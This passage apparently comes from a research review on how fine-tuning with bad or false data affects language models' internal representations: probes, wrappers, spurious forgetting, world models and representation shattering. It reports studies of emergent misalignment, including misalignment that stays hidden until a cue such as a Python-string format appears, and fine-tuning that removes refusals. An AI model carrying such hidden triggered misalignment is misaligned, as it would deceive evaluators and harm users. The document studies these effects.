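| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 | 0.306 |

The rank correlation between size and shift in this table is about −0.1. Two of the extreme values may have other causes. Ministral-3 also lost nearly seven points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost ability. In Qwen3.8, the LoRA adapters changed attention in only 16 of 64 layers, which may have limited the effect of fine-tuning. Each model had only one training run per dataset, and no model was large enough to test for a threshold at 200 billion parameters.

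Larger models may be easier to change in any direction. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), the number of examples needed to correct risky dispositions fell by about 30% with each doubling of model size. If good data also works faster on larger models, their misalignment is a sign of efficient learning rather than a particular weakness to bad data, though they would still be less resistant to it.

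### Can a representation that moves so easily be robust?

One objection is that a representation should not be called robust if a few thousand bad examples can redirect it. Whether this is right depends on what has to stay the same for a representation to count as robust.

The toxic persona feature is robust in several respects. Wang and colleagues could still read it after fine-tuning, using an autoencoder trained on pretraining data. Steering changed the answers, which shows that the model still used the feature, and it still affected many subjects. Fine-tuning changed how active the feature was. Kumar and colleagues' idea of stability allows for this change, because it requires only that the regularities of the subject survive. A model that moves from one coherent character to another meets that requirement better than one whose answers become incoherent.

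For the model to stay honest, the feature's usual level of activity must stay fixed. By that standard, the objection is correct, and the model is fragile because of the same features that make it coherent.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that fine-tuning also damages the representations themselves. They asked models to answer a morality questionnaire, on a scale from 0 to 5, in the role of 100 different people. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning on insecure code and 73% after. It and three other models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly in the same role.

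They then measured how activations in Qwen3-235B varied across 1,000 roles using the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions contain most of the variation. The ratio equals 10 if ten directions contribute equally and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. It was lower in the model trained on insecure code than in the original model or one trained on secure code, most clearly in the final layers. Sturgeon and colleagues found that emergent misalignment rotated the truth direction in Llama 3.3 70B, which also suggests that it changes more than the activity of a few features.

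Much of the damage to behaviour isn't specific to bad data, though. Across the four models, Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. The comparison of activations used only one training run for each kind of code, so the difference in Qwen3 could partly be due to chance variation between runs.

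## The view that fine-tuning changes outputs and leaves knowledge in place

On the fourth view, fine-tuning seldom damages a model's representations, though Costa and Vicente's results suggest that it can, because it mostly changes how the model uses what it has already encoded. If so, the model's behaviour after fine-tuning is poor evidence about its representations, whether its answers change or stay the same.

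In a very small model, fine-tuning can reverse every answer without changing the activations. Suppose the activations contain a feature t, which is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the model answers "true" whenever w × t is positive. With w = 1, it gets every statement right. If someone then trains it on inverted labels until w is −1, it gets every statement wrong, but t stays the same for each one, and the CKA between the old and new activations is exactly 1. A few correct examples would be enough to make w positive again, so quick recovery is one sign that the feature survived.

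### Wrappers

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, introduced the term "wrapper" for a small, localised change that fine-tuning adds to an existing capability. They worked mainly with small transformers whose capabilities they had chosen. In their main experiment, they trained a model to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

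Models that had rarely been trained to count b's in pretraining (0.1% of the examples) relied on this shortcut. After fine-tuning, they counted b's well only in strings that followed the pattern, and they quickly became much worse at counting a's when asked to. Yet a linear probe could still read the number of a's from their activations. At the lower of two learning rates, deleting the 5 to 15 neurons that made up the wrapper restored the ability to count a's and made the models worse at counting b's.

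Jain and colleagues also retrained the fine-tuned models to count a's. Models with more early training on counting b's recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with hardly any took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count b's but not a's needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The evidence for a wrapper was clearest in the models with hardly any early training on b's, but those models needed only modestly fewer steps than the comparison model.

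They found a larger saving in training steps with models that write short children's stories. Fine-tuning one of these models to avoid plot twists reduced twists to 12% of its stories, and 300 steps of retraining brought them back to 81%. A model that had never seen twists also started at 12%, but took 3,000 steps to reach 81%. Individual figures are noisy, since another model went from 88% to 50% and then to 75% as retraining continued.

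These results apply to fine-tuning at low learning rates, a tenth and a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At the higher rate, the probe became less accurate in models with little early training on b's. The answers in the fine-tuning data were also correct, even where a model could produce them with a shortcut.

### Forgetting that reverses

Fast relearning is ambiguous, because a model might be learning the old skill again rather than recovering it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ruled out the first possibility with biographies of invented people. They trained a model on 100,000 of these people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer, and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell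 from nearly 100% to about 10%.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the facts were gone by retraining copies of the model on half of the original questions and testing them on the other half. The retraining could not have taught the facts needed for the test, but accuracy returned to nearly 100% in copies taken during the first 150 steps, and to 96% in a copy taken at the end. They call this spurious forgetting, in which the model keeps its knowledge but loses the ability to apply it to the task.

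They found a similar pattern with refusals. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to change its role cut the share of harmful requests it resisted from 100% to zero. Fine-tuning it on ten harmful requests answered with refusals brought the share back to about 99%.

However, the bottom layers, including the one that first turns tokens into activations, mattered most, and the shift in activations spread upwards from there, so the change was not confined to a thin layer near the output. Freezing the bottom layers raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%. A model's activations can therefore change a lot while its facts remain recoverable.

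Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, describe a model that partly recovered forgotten facts without any retraining on old material. They first taught the model facts, such as home towns, about two groups of people, drawing the answers for group A from one set and those for group B from a separate set. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from group B's set. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

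A shift shared by all the old facts caused the collapse. Suppose the model gives a person's real home town a score of 5, other towns in the first set 3, and towns in the second set 2. If fine-tuning adds 4 to every town in the second set, those towns score 6 and the model gives a wrong answer, although it still ranks the right town above the rest of its set. Subtracting 4 restores the right answer. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change from the model's actual scores, the collapse disappeared. CKA can miss such a shift because it subtracts the average activation before comparing two models.

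The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in which a transformer rescales its activations to a fixed size. If the part that identifies a particular fact has size 1 and the shared shift grows to 3, rescaling shrinks the fact's part to 1/√(1² + 3²), or about 0.32. This shrinkage eventually interferes with the new facts too, so training reverses the shift. The slow decline remained after Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift, because it came from separate changes to individual facts. They regard only this decline as real forgetting.

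They found the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an open model that had learned its facts from ordinary text. The old facts returned when the new facts were about invented people, but not when the new facts were about the manufacturers of real products. A product's type is a clue to who makes it, so the shared shift probably stayed useful. In both cases, removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction had no effect.

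When the new answers came from both sets, the model forgot slowly instead of collapsing. If bad data works the same way, answers that are all wrong in the same way would quickly hide a model's knowledge, while scattered wrong answers would hide little of it but gradually erase it. But neither Zheng's nor Palit's biography experiments trained a model on wrong answers about people it already knew.

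### Behaviour and representation in the same models

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured both refusals and how well harmfulness could be linearly decoded from internal representations in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. All the training data were harmless, but such training can still weaken refusals. Llama-3.1-8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. It offered a plan after training on 1,600 general instructions, but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematical word problems.

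The researchers trained linear probes on each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied those probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the separation was as good as before in all 138 fine-tuned versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, and 87% in the others. The separation at this token tended to shrink more in models whose compliance rose more (rank correlation −0.87).

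This is strong evidence that a behaviour can fail while a probe can still detect the distinction behind it. The conclusion also depends heavily on where a researcher probes, since a probe at the last token alone would have suggested that fine-tuning was eroding the distinction.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model still uses its old encoding by comparing base models with versions trained to follow instructions. They took activations from a base model processing a true statement, such as one placing a city in the right country, and copied them into the tuned model while it processed a false one. This almost always pushed the tuned model towards answering "true", so it could still use the old encoding. Copying in the other direction often failed, which suggests that training had also added new representations.

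### Wrong answers and surviving belief

*Knowingly Wrong* looks for the same gap in models trained on falsehoods. The researchers had a model write wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports rules, and then rewrite them three times to make them worse. They sorted the answers into five levels, using GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of how wrong each one was. For a problem whose answer is 108, one level-1 solution gave 110 and a level-3 solution gave 324. The grading looks rough in places. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, "Madrid" was rated level 1 and "London" level 3.

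They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest mathematical errors, and to more than 60% after training on the worst. Its scores on general knowledge changed little. Across all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had assigned lower probability to the training answers.

On new questions from the same subjects, the fine-tuned models wrote answers about as wrong as those they had trained on. But in a multiple-choice test, they still gave more probability to the true answer than to the false ones. However, as the training answers became more wrong, a truth probe became less able to distinguish answers of that kind from true ones.

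The multiple-choice probabilities are outputs too, although they seem to show that the models kept their knowledge. Fine-tuning had trained the models to write false sentences but not to pick false multiple-choice answers, so the result may show only that the new behaviour was tied to one format. Of the three measures, only the probe uses activations, and its results moved towards the falsehoods.

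A second group of experiments changed one fact at a time. For example, one model learned that Remain had won the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on EU membership. The researchers chose 12 facts that the original model clearly encoded correctly, and after training they calculated

surviving belief = (average probe score of true statements − average probe score of false statements) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. If the true statements about the referendum average 2.0, the false ones 0.5, and s is 1, surviving belief is 1.5. If training moves the averages to 0.3 and 1.1, it is −0.8, and the falsehood has overtaken the truth.

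Every model stated the false claim in its answers, but the models varied widely in how much they still believed the true fact. Models that kept more of this belief were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on the questions from Betley's team and 0.77 on a second set from the UK's AI Security Institute. Training on the fact about Pluto produced more misalignment than the surviving belief predicted, and according to the paper's later discussion, the 0.96 correlation excludes it.

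The researchers also compared two ways of producing the false answers. For the "instructed" version, they told a model to answer incorrectly on the basis of the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the "immersive" version, they described a world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this was true. They removed these prompts before training, so the fine-tuned model saw only questions and answers. Immersive answers caused less misalignment for all 12 facts on the questions from Betley's team, and for 11 on the other set, with one tie. They also left surviving belief below zero in most cases.

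These experiments partly support the view. Although the models gave similar answers about the trained fact, their representations of it differed, so the answers alone could not show whether the true fact was still represented. But fine-tuning did not always leave knowledge in place, since the immersive answers often replaced it.

It is less clear that surviving belief causes misalignment. Nobody altered that belief directly, and immersive answers did less harm than instructed ones even at the same level of surviving belief. Something else in the text probably matters. A simple word-counting classifier could tell immersive and instructed answers apart 89% of the time, and the instructed answers scored higher on a direction for sycophancy for all seven facts checked. A model told to mislead may write in a recognisable style, and fine-tuning may pass on that style along with the false claim.

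The researchers tested only LoRA, on Qwen and Gemma models. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA usually adds strong new directions to a model's weight matrices that full fine-tuning does not, so full fine-tuning might preserve more or less of what the model originally believed.

LoRA can also make probe results misleading. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) used LoRA to train two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. LoRA left a trace that probes could detect almost perfectly, whatever the training data contained. The direction that separated the "honest" and "dishonest" versions also worked little better than chance on paraphrased questions. Surviving belief should be less affected by the LoRA trace because it compares true and false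 statements within one model, but it could still depend on the wording of those statements.

### Behaviour that only looks unchanged

The view also implies that unchanged answers are weak evidence that fine-tuning had no effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, the cues that expose hidden misalignment resemble the training examples. In one experiment, GPT-4o trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

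The effect was larger with insecure code. Even when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary, harmless conversations, it gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With an added instruction to format each answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0% for that model and to 22.3% for one trained on only 20% insecure code. If one user request in a hundred contained such a cue, the second model's overall rate would be about 0.2%, which a general test could easily miss.

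A cue can also reveal effects of training that had looked harmless, such as training on insecure code that Betley's team presented as teaching material. In GPT-4.1 trained on that code, prompts resembling the original requests raised the rate from near zero to 7.1%, but GPT-4o reached only 0.3%.

Training on good data afterward worked better than mixing it in. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, GPT-4o had a rate of 0.41% with the coding instruction. That was about ten times its rate without the instruction, but still very low.

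These experiments measured only outputs. A narrow switch that responds to fish or Python would be a wrapper in Jain's sense, and might leave most of the model's representations unchanged. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature is better evidence of hidden internal change, because it became more active even when there was too little bad data to noticeably affect the model's answers.

### Training that rewrites knowledge

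Some training does more than hide what a model knows. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied methods meant to make a model forget particular texts. One method replaces the correct targets with random ones, which amounts to fine-tuning on entirely bad data. They applied it to Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for 100 forgetting requests in a row, then briefly retrained the model on the forgotten texts. The table gives the model's accuracy on those texts.

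| Learning rate | Original | After random targets | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9% | 0.4% | 80.5% |
| 0.000005 | 78.9% | 0.1% | 80.8% |
| 0.00003 | 78.9% | 0.0% | 4.3% |

Accuracy collapsed almost completely at all three rates, and the model recovered at only two of them. Some of that recovery could be new learning, because the retraining used the forgotten texts, but the same retraining restored almost nothing at the rate in the last row. At that rate the model had also lost the texts it was supposed to keep, so the loss extended to its knowledge in general.

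Before any retraining, Xu and colleagues could see a difference in the activations between models that would recover and models that would not. For a related method, which trains a model to give the unwanted texts a lower probability, they measured how far the activations had moved along their two main directions. The average distance was 133 at the highest learning rate, compared with 12 and 10 at the lower ones. Accuracy was low in every case and predicted recovery much less well.

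A high learning rate and many requests destroyed knowledge indiscriminately, but training can also replace a single fact. Slocum and colleagues implanted falsehoods with synthetic documents and found that the most plausible ones became linearly indistinguishable from true statements. A specially trained probe could still pick out most of the others. Direct edits to a model's knowledge can be much shallower. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports superficial edits in models that scored almost perfectly on conventional tests. Synthetic documents and the immersive answers in *Knowingly Wrong* both present a falsehood as part of a coherent world, which may be why they can replace the old encoding of a fact instead of overriding it.

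## Whether a readable representation also governs learning

Many of the experiments so far used linear probes to check whether a representation survived fine-tuning, but a probe can't show what the next round of training will change. The four views differ on this point. New training has to act on the encoding that the probe reads if good representations make a model resistant, or if shared representations spread bad data. If fine-tuning mostly adds wrappers, it mostly acts on something else.

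Researchers can directly test whether a readable representation also governs learning by teaching a model new facts and checking whether it adds them to the encoding it already has.

### New cities on an old map

Park did this with the networks trained on code-numbered cities. The 5,075 cities have fixed positions on a flat map. The seven tasks are to determine the distance between two cities, the compass direction from one to another, the angle formed by three, the area of a triangle, the perimeter of a polygon, whether a city lies inside a group of others, and whether two line segments cross. The networks were small transformers with six layers.

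Park first trained a separate network on each task. The line-crossing network never learned its task, and the others arranged the cities quite differently. For example, training on distances produced thread-like structures, while training on compass directions produced separate clusters. CKA between networks trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48, and the distance network differed most from the rest.

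Networks trained on two tasks at once were much more alike, even when they had no task in common. Their average CKA in the upper layers was about 0.85, and adding a third task hardly raised it there. Since networks with no task in common shared only the cities, training on several tasks seems to push a network towards a particular kind of map. Line crossing also became learnable when trained alongside any other task.

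A network trained on all seven tasks learned them all. Park plotted its activations along their main directions of variation and got a recognisable world map without using a probe. By the usual standards of interpretability research, this is an excellent world model.

Park then invented a group of 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, together called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task network on questions about them. Each run used 100,000 questions from one task, each involving at least one Atlantis city, along with 20,000 of the original questions and, for each task, 256 examples about ordinary cities. The new data didn't contradict the old, because adding Atlantis changed none of the correct answers about existing cities. If the network put the new cities on its shared map, learning about them through one task should have let it answer questions about them in the other six.

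For tasks with numerical answers, Park measured this as

improvement = ln(error before / error after) / ln(error before / usual error)

where the usual error is the network's error on ordinary cities. If the error on Atlantis questions falls from 1,000 to 100 and the usual error is 10, the improvement is 0.5.

Training on angles significantly improved results on all the tasks, while training on distances improved only the distance answers. The distance data contained enough information to place the new cities, because distances to three cities not on one line fix a position on a flat map, and the data included at least 1,000 distances per new city on average.

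Park also fine-tuned the network on all 21 pairs of tasks. Some pairs did clearly worse on a test task than the better of their two members did alone, and all of these pairs included distance. Adding correct and consistent distance data therefore made the network worse at using the new cities in other tasks.

Park trained a probe to predict locations from the network's activations for 4,000 ordinary cities, then applied it to the new cities in Atlantis. The probe placed the new cities fairly accurately when the fine-tuning data didn't include distances, but its errors were nearly ten times as large when the data did. In a control network whose pretraining data included Atlantis, the probe located those cities as well as any others, so their position in the middle of the ocean didn't cause the errors. A network with about four times as many parameters also generalised poorly after training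 on distances.

### Forward and backward modularity

The forward pass turns an input into an answer, and the backward pass computes the gradient, which determines how the weights change. Park concludes that a network can be modular in the forward pass, with every task using one tidy map, but not in the backward pass. Park hypothesizes that training on distances stores new cities in "hidden spaces", directions in the activations that the distance task uses but that probes and plots don't show.

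A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a network encodes each city's position along one axis as two features, m and h, which are equal for every city it saw in pretraining. Most tasks use only m, but the distance task uses m + 3h. A new city's true position is 2.5, so its value in the distance task should be 10. Both features start at zero for this city, and training on the distance task can adjust them directly. Gradient descent changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so it ends at m = 1 and h = 3 (1 + 3 × 3 = 10). The distance answers are now right, but the tasks that use only m place the city at 1 instead of 2.5. Nobody could have predicted this error by probing the old cities, because m gave all their positions exactly.

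Park warns that the findings are correlational. The similarity between two single-task networks partly predicted how well fine-tuning the seven-task network on one task would help it with the other. This is puzzling because the seven-task network is separate and has its own shared map. Park doesn't claim that making the single-task representations more similar would improve generalisation.

The evidence that divergent tasks do harm also comes from a single task. The distance task had the most unusual representation and caused the harm, but something else about distance questions could be responsible. Training settings may matter too. Park used a learning rate one-thirtieth of the pretraining rate and found that a larger batch size made answers about both old and new cities worse.

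Even so, one clear counterexample is enough to refute the general rule that a readable representation also governs learning. The probe could read an accurate map before fine-tuning, but the network still learned new facts without adding them to that map.

### Inferring a world model from what a network learns

Vafa and colleagues examine how a network generalises after fine-tuning, rather than reading its activations. They start from a proposed world model, which assigns each input x to a state φ(x). In a board game, the input could be a list of moves and the state the resulting position. They create many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state, fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each, and study each copy's predictions for other inputs. A network that has learned the world model should generalise by state. A network's inductive bias is its tendency towards some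 generalisations over others when the data allow many.

For yes-or-no answers, they calculate two scores:

R-IB = P(f(x) = f(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(f(x) = f(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Here f is the network after fine-tuning on one of the datasets, and the probabilities are averages over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures whether the network respects states, meaning that it gives the same answer to inputs in the same state. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states, meaning that it gives different answers to inputs in different states.

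Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line and moves left (L) or right (R). The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, and RR ends at position 3. Four datasets label the positions "yes" or "no" at random, and after training on each, a network makes these predictions:

| Dataset | R (position 2) | RRL (position 2) | RR (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no |
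| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes |

The predictions for R and RRL agree in three of the four datasets, so R-IB is 0.75. Comparing R with RR and RRL with RR gives eight pairs of predictions from different positions, and three pairs disagree, so D-IB is 0.375. An ideal learner would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because two positions with random labels get different labels half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative. A linear rescaling would turn the R-IB into 0.5 and the D-IB into 0.75.

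Neither R-IB nor D-IB means much alone. A network that always answers "yes" has a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses at random has a nearly perfect D-IB because its answers differ about half the time.

### Orbits

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The proposed world model was Newtonian mechanics, in which the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

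They fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of this state. After fine-tuning, the network often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with similar states.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the predictions came from a simple nearest-neighbour method that had access to the true state, the search found Newton's law every time.

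One difficulty with this test is that a planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass. A network trained on such orbits can therefore learn almost nothing about that mass, even though the force depends on it. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the network two known forces from each test system. They also repeated the experiment with two bodies of similar mass, and the implied force, proportional to m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

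### Lattices and Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested five kinds of network on Othello and on a lattice, which is a line of positions like the one in the example. The table shows results for three of these networks: a transformer, an older recurrent design called an LSTM, and Mamba-2, a newer alternative to the transformer. The untrained versions started fine-tuning from random weights.

| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
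|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the five-position lattice, pretraining made all the networks respect states more, though the scores fell as the number of positions grew. On Othello, the pretrained transformer's top choice was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but the model respected board positions no better than the untrained one and distinguished them less well.

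The networks may have learned a coarser state than the board. Two different Othello positions can allow the same legal moves, and training a network to predict moves does little to make it distinguish them. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs whose legal moves differed. All five networks showed this gap.

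In the 2022 Othello study, researchers recovered the board position from a network's activations. Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that such a network may not generalise according to the board position when it learns something new. The comparison is indirect, because they didn't probe the activations of the same networks. Their Othello test also covered only the first ten moves of the game.

The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 training examples per dataset, the pretrained transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36. With 500 examples, its R-IB was 0.58 and its D-IB was 0.85. Researchers comparing models by these scores would have to use the same fine-tuning procedure for each model.

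### Does the score predict performance on new tasks?

If R-IB and D-IB measure something that governs learning, they should predict how well a network learns other tasks that depend on the board. Vafa and colleagues tested three such tasks, including deciding whether the board has more black or white tiles. They combined the scores as R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and correlated this ratio with accuracy. They report absolute correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, and conclude that networks with a stronger bias towards the board do better on new tasks.

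Their published figures don't support this conclusion. Calculating the ratio for all ten networks, five pretrained and five untrained, gives correlations of the same size but negative, meaning that networks with a higher ratio were less accurate. Much of the negative correlation comes from an untrained RNN, the simplest recurrent design, which had a ratio of about 23, while no other network's ratio exceeded 5. The correlations are still negative among the five pretrained networks, but five is too few to establish a trend.

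Pretraining did help with the new tasks. It raised the transformer's accuracy on which colour had more tiles from 75.4% to 95.6% and lowered its ratio from 4.5 to 1.9. The pretrained transformer must have had something useful for answering questions about the board that these two scores don't measure.

The orbit results are therefore the stronger part of the study. They show that a model can predict accurately and still generalise poorly to related quantities. But researchers can't yet use R-IB and D-IB as general measures of how well a representation supports later learning, let alone how well it resists bad data.

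### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

A network might represent something clearly but fail to use it when learning because its representations are fractured and entangled. Kumar and colleagues suggest that ordinary training tends to produce such representations. When representations are entangled, mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with one another. In a fractured network, training might correct one copy of a concept and leave the others unchanged, as in the calculation with m and h.

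Their main evidence comes from the networks that draw a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so each network contains one picture. Any neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, so researchers can see how the network builds up the image.

The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where users repeatedly chose which images to breed. The network that generates it contains symmetrical patterns from the early layers onwards. Changing one weight adjusts the height of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink.

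Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture to copy the image. The copy looked the same, but its neurons showed irregular patches, and the left-right symmetry appeared only in the final layer. Changing any one of its weights distorted the skull in a meaningless way. The two networks still differed when many weights were changed together along random directions, so the difference doesn't depend on changing one weight at a time.

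"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" suggests that the order of learning matters. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull became symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull, so later changes could build on the symmetry. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted to the finished image from the start.

The evidence from language models is less direct. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but each time it gave 10 as the sum of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It might have learned one general way to add, or it might have separate mechanisms that cover more cases, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

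Kumar and colleagues argue that fracture could harm generalisation, creativity and continual learning, but they present these effects only as possibilities in large models. Changing weights by hand is also different from training, so the experiments don't show how either skull network would respond to new training data, including bad data.

Two other papers extend the argument. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) argues that fragmentation is the default because training usually finds patchwork solutions first, and there is little pressure to unify them once predictions are good enough. This fits the Othello results, where identifying the legal moves was good enough. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that fractured and entangled representations cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites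 old abilities.

Entanglement could plausibly have that effect, but fracture might have the opposite effect, as isolated features did in the linear network that Feng and colleagues analysed. A fractured model might keep a correct copy of a fact for one context after bad data had corrupted another copy used elsewhere.

### Training for regular representations

The closest thing to a test of whether better-organised representations improve learning is a method from Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the skull study. They train a second network to compress the activations or attention weights of the main one through a narrow bottleneck. The main network has to learn its task while also keeping its internal patterns easy to compress:

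total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

The second network updates only on the patterns it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it would adapt to irregular patterns and stop pushing the main network to change them.

With this method, networks trained to draw a butterfly developed visibly more regular patterns. Sheppard and colleagues then trained small transformers on division modulo 97. Such networks typically memorise the training problems and learn to solve new ones only much later. With ordinary weight decay, which keeps the weights small, a typical network needed 98,000 steps to solve new problems. The best version of the method cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the method cut the number from about 1.26 million to 11,000, although two of the eight runs with it didn't succeed within the allowed time.

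In some versions, even a compressor with fixed random weights made learning two to three times as fast. Part of the gain may therefore come simply from restricting the activations, rather than from anything the compressor learned about good structure.

The results concern how quickly a network learns its first task from correct answers. Sheppard and colleagues expect benefits for continual learning but haven't demonstrated them. The method might also make scattered wrong answers harder to memorise, because isolated exceptions are difficult to compress. A consistent false rule could be as regular as a true one, so the pressure to compress might not protect against it and could even help the network learn it.

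### Facts that contradict the stored structure

All of these experiments used new data consistent with the true world. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a new fact contradicts a structure the network has already learned.

A two-layer transformer was trained on 2,048 invented entities arranged in three separate rings, each containing all of them. For each entity, it learned which others were up to four places away in either direction. It recalled 94–99% of these facts and could work out relations it had never seen stated directly. Its activations for the entities also formed a ring.

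They then changed one fact at a time with ROME, an editing method that calculates a direct change to the weights instead of training on examples. For instance, an edit might make the network answer that an entity's neighbour is the one two places further along. To measure the damage to the ring, they compared the distances between all pairs of entities in activation space before the edit (D) and after it (D*):

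distortion = ‖D* − D‖ / ‖D‖

A score of zero means the distances didn't change. The table gives average results for relations the editing method was supposed to protect.

| Places moved by the false edit | Change in recall (percentage points) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.3 |

A false edit that moved an entity one place from its true position did little harm to other facts. Moving an entity two or more places destroyed most of what the network could recall, including facts from rings the edit had not targeted. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering.

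Using the same method to correct the network's mistakes also lowered recall, by about 22 points on average, far more than a false edit of one place did. How much an edit disturbs the existing structure may therefore matter more than whether it is true, although the corrections and the false edits involved different facts. Among the corrected networks, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

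The researchers found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose activations for the months of the year form a ring. They used a related method to insert 36 false statements about the order of the months. One version placed August, instead of September, eight months after January, and others placed July or June there. Larger errors distorted the ring more and lowered the model's score on a general reasoning benchmark.

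Nishi and colleagues regard the experiments with different distances as approximate interventions on the geometry. They consider the results strong but not conclusive evidence that shattering causes the loss of accuracy. A larger error may also require a larger change to the weights, which could harm the ring and the answers separately.

Fine-tuning could do much less damage than this kind of editing because it takes many small steps, and a typical dataset contains correct examples that can help restore the structure. The experiments show that even a clear and useful representation can be fragile when a contradictory fact is forced into it, but they don't show that ordinary bad data would have this effect.

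### Implications for bad data

Suppose someone trained Park's seven-task network on false distances for Paris. If the network learned them in directions that only the distance task uses, its distance answers would be warped, but its compass directions and angles would stay right. A probe would still recover an intact map. A researcher who tested the other six tasks would call the network resistant, even though it had learned the false distances outside the representation that the tasks share.

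If fine-tuning on the false distances did move Paris on the shared map, the network's other answers about Paris would change too. The network would then be less resistant because its tasks depend on one encoding. A probe could find the same clear map before fine-tuning in either case, so probing alone can't predict which will happen.

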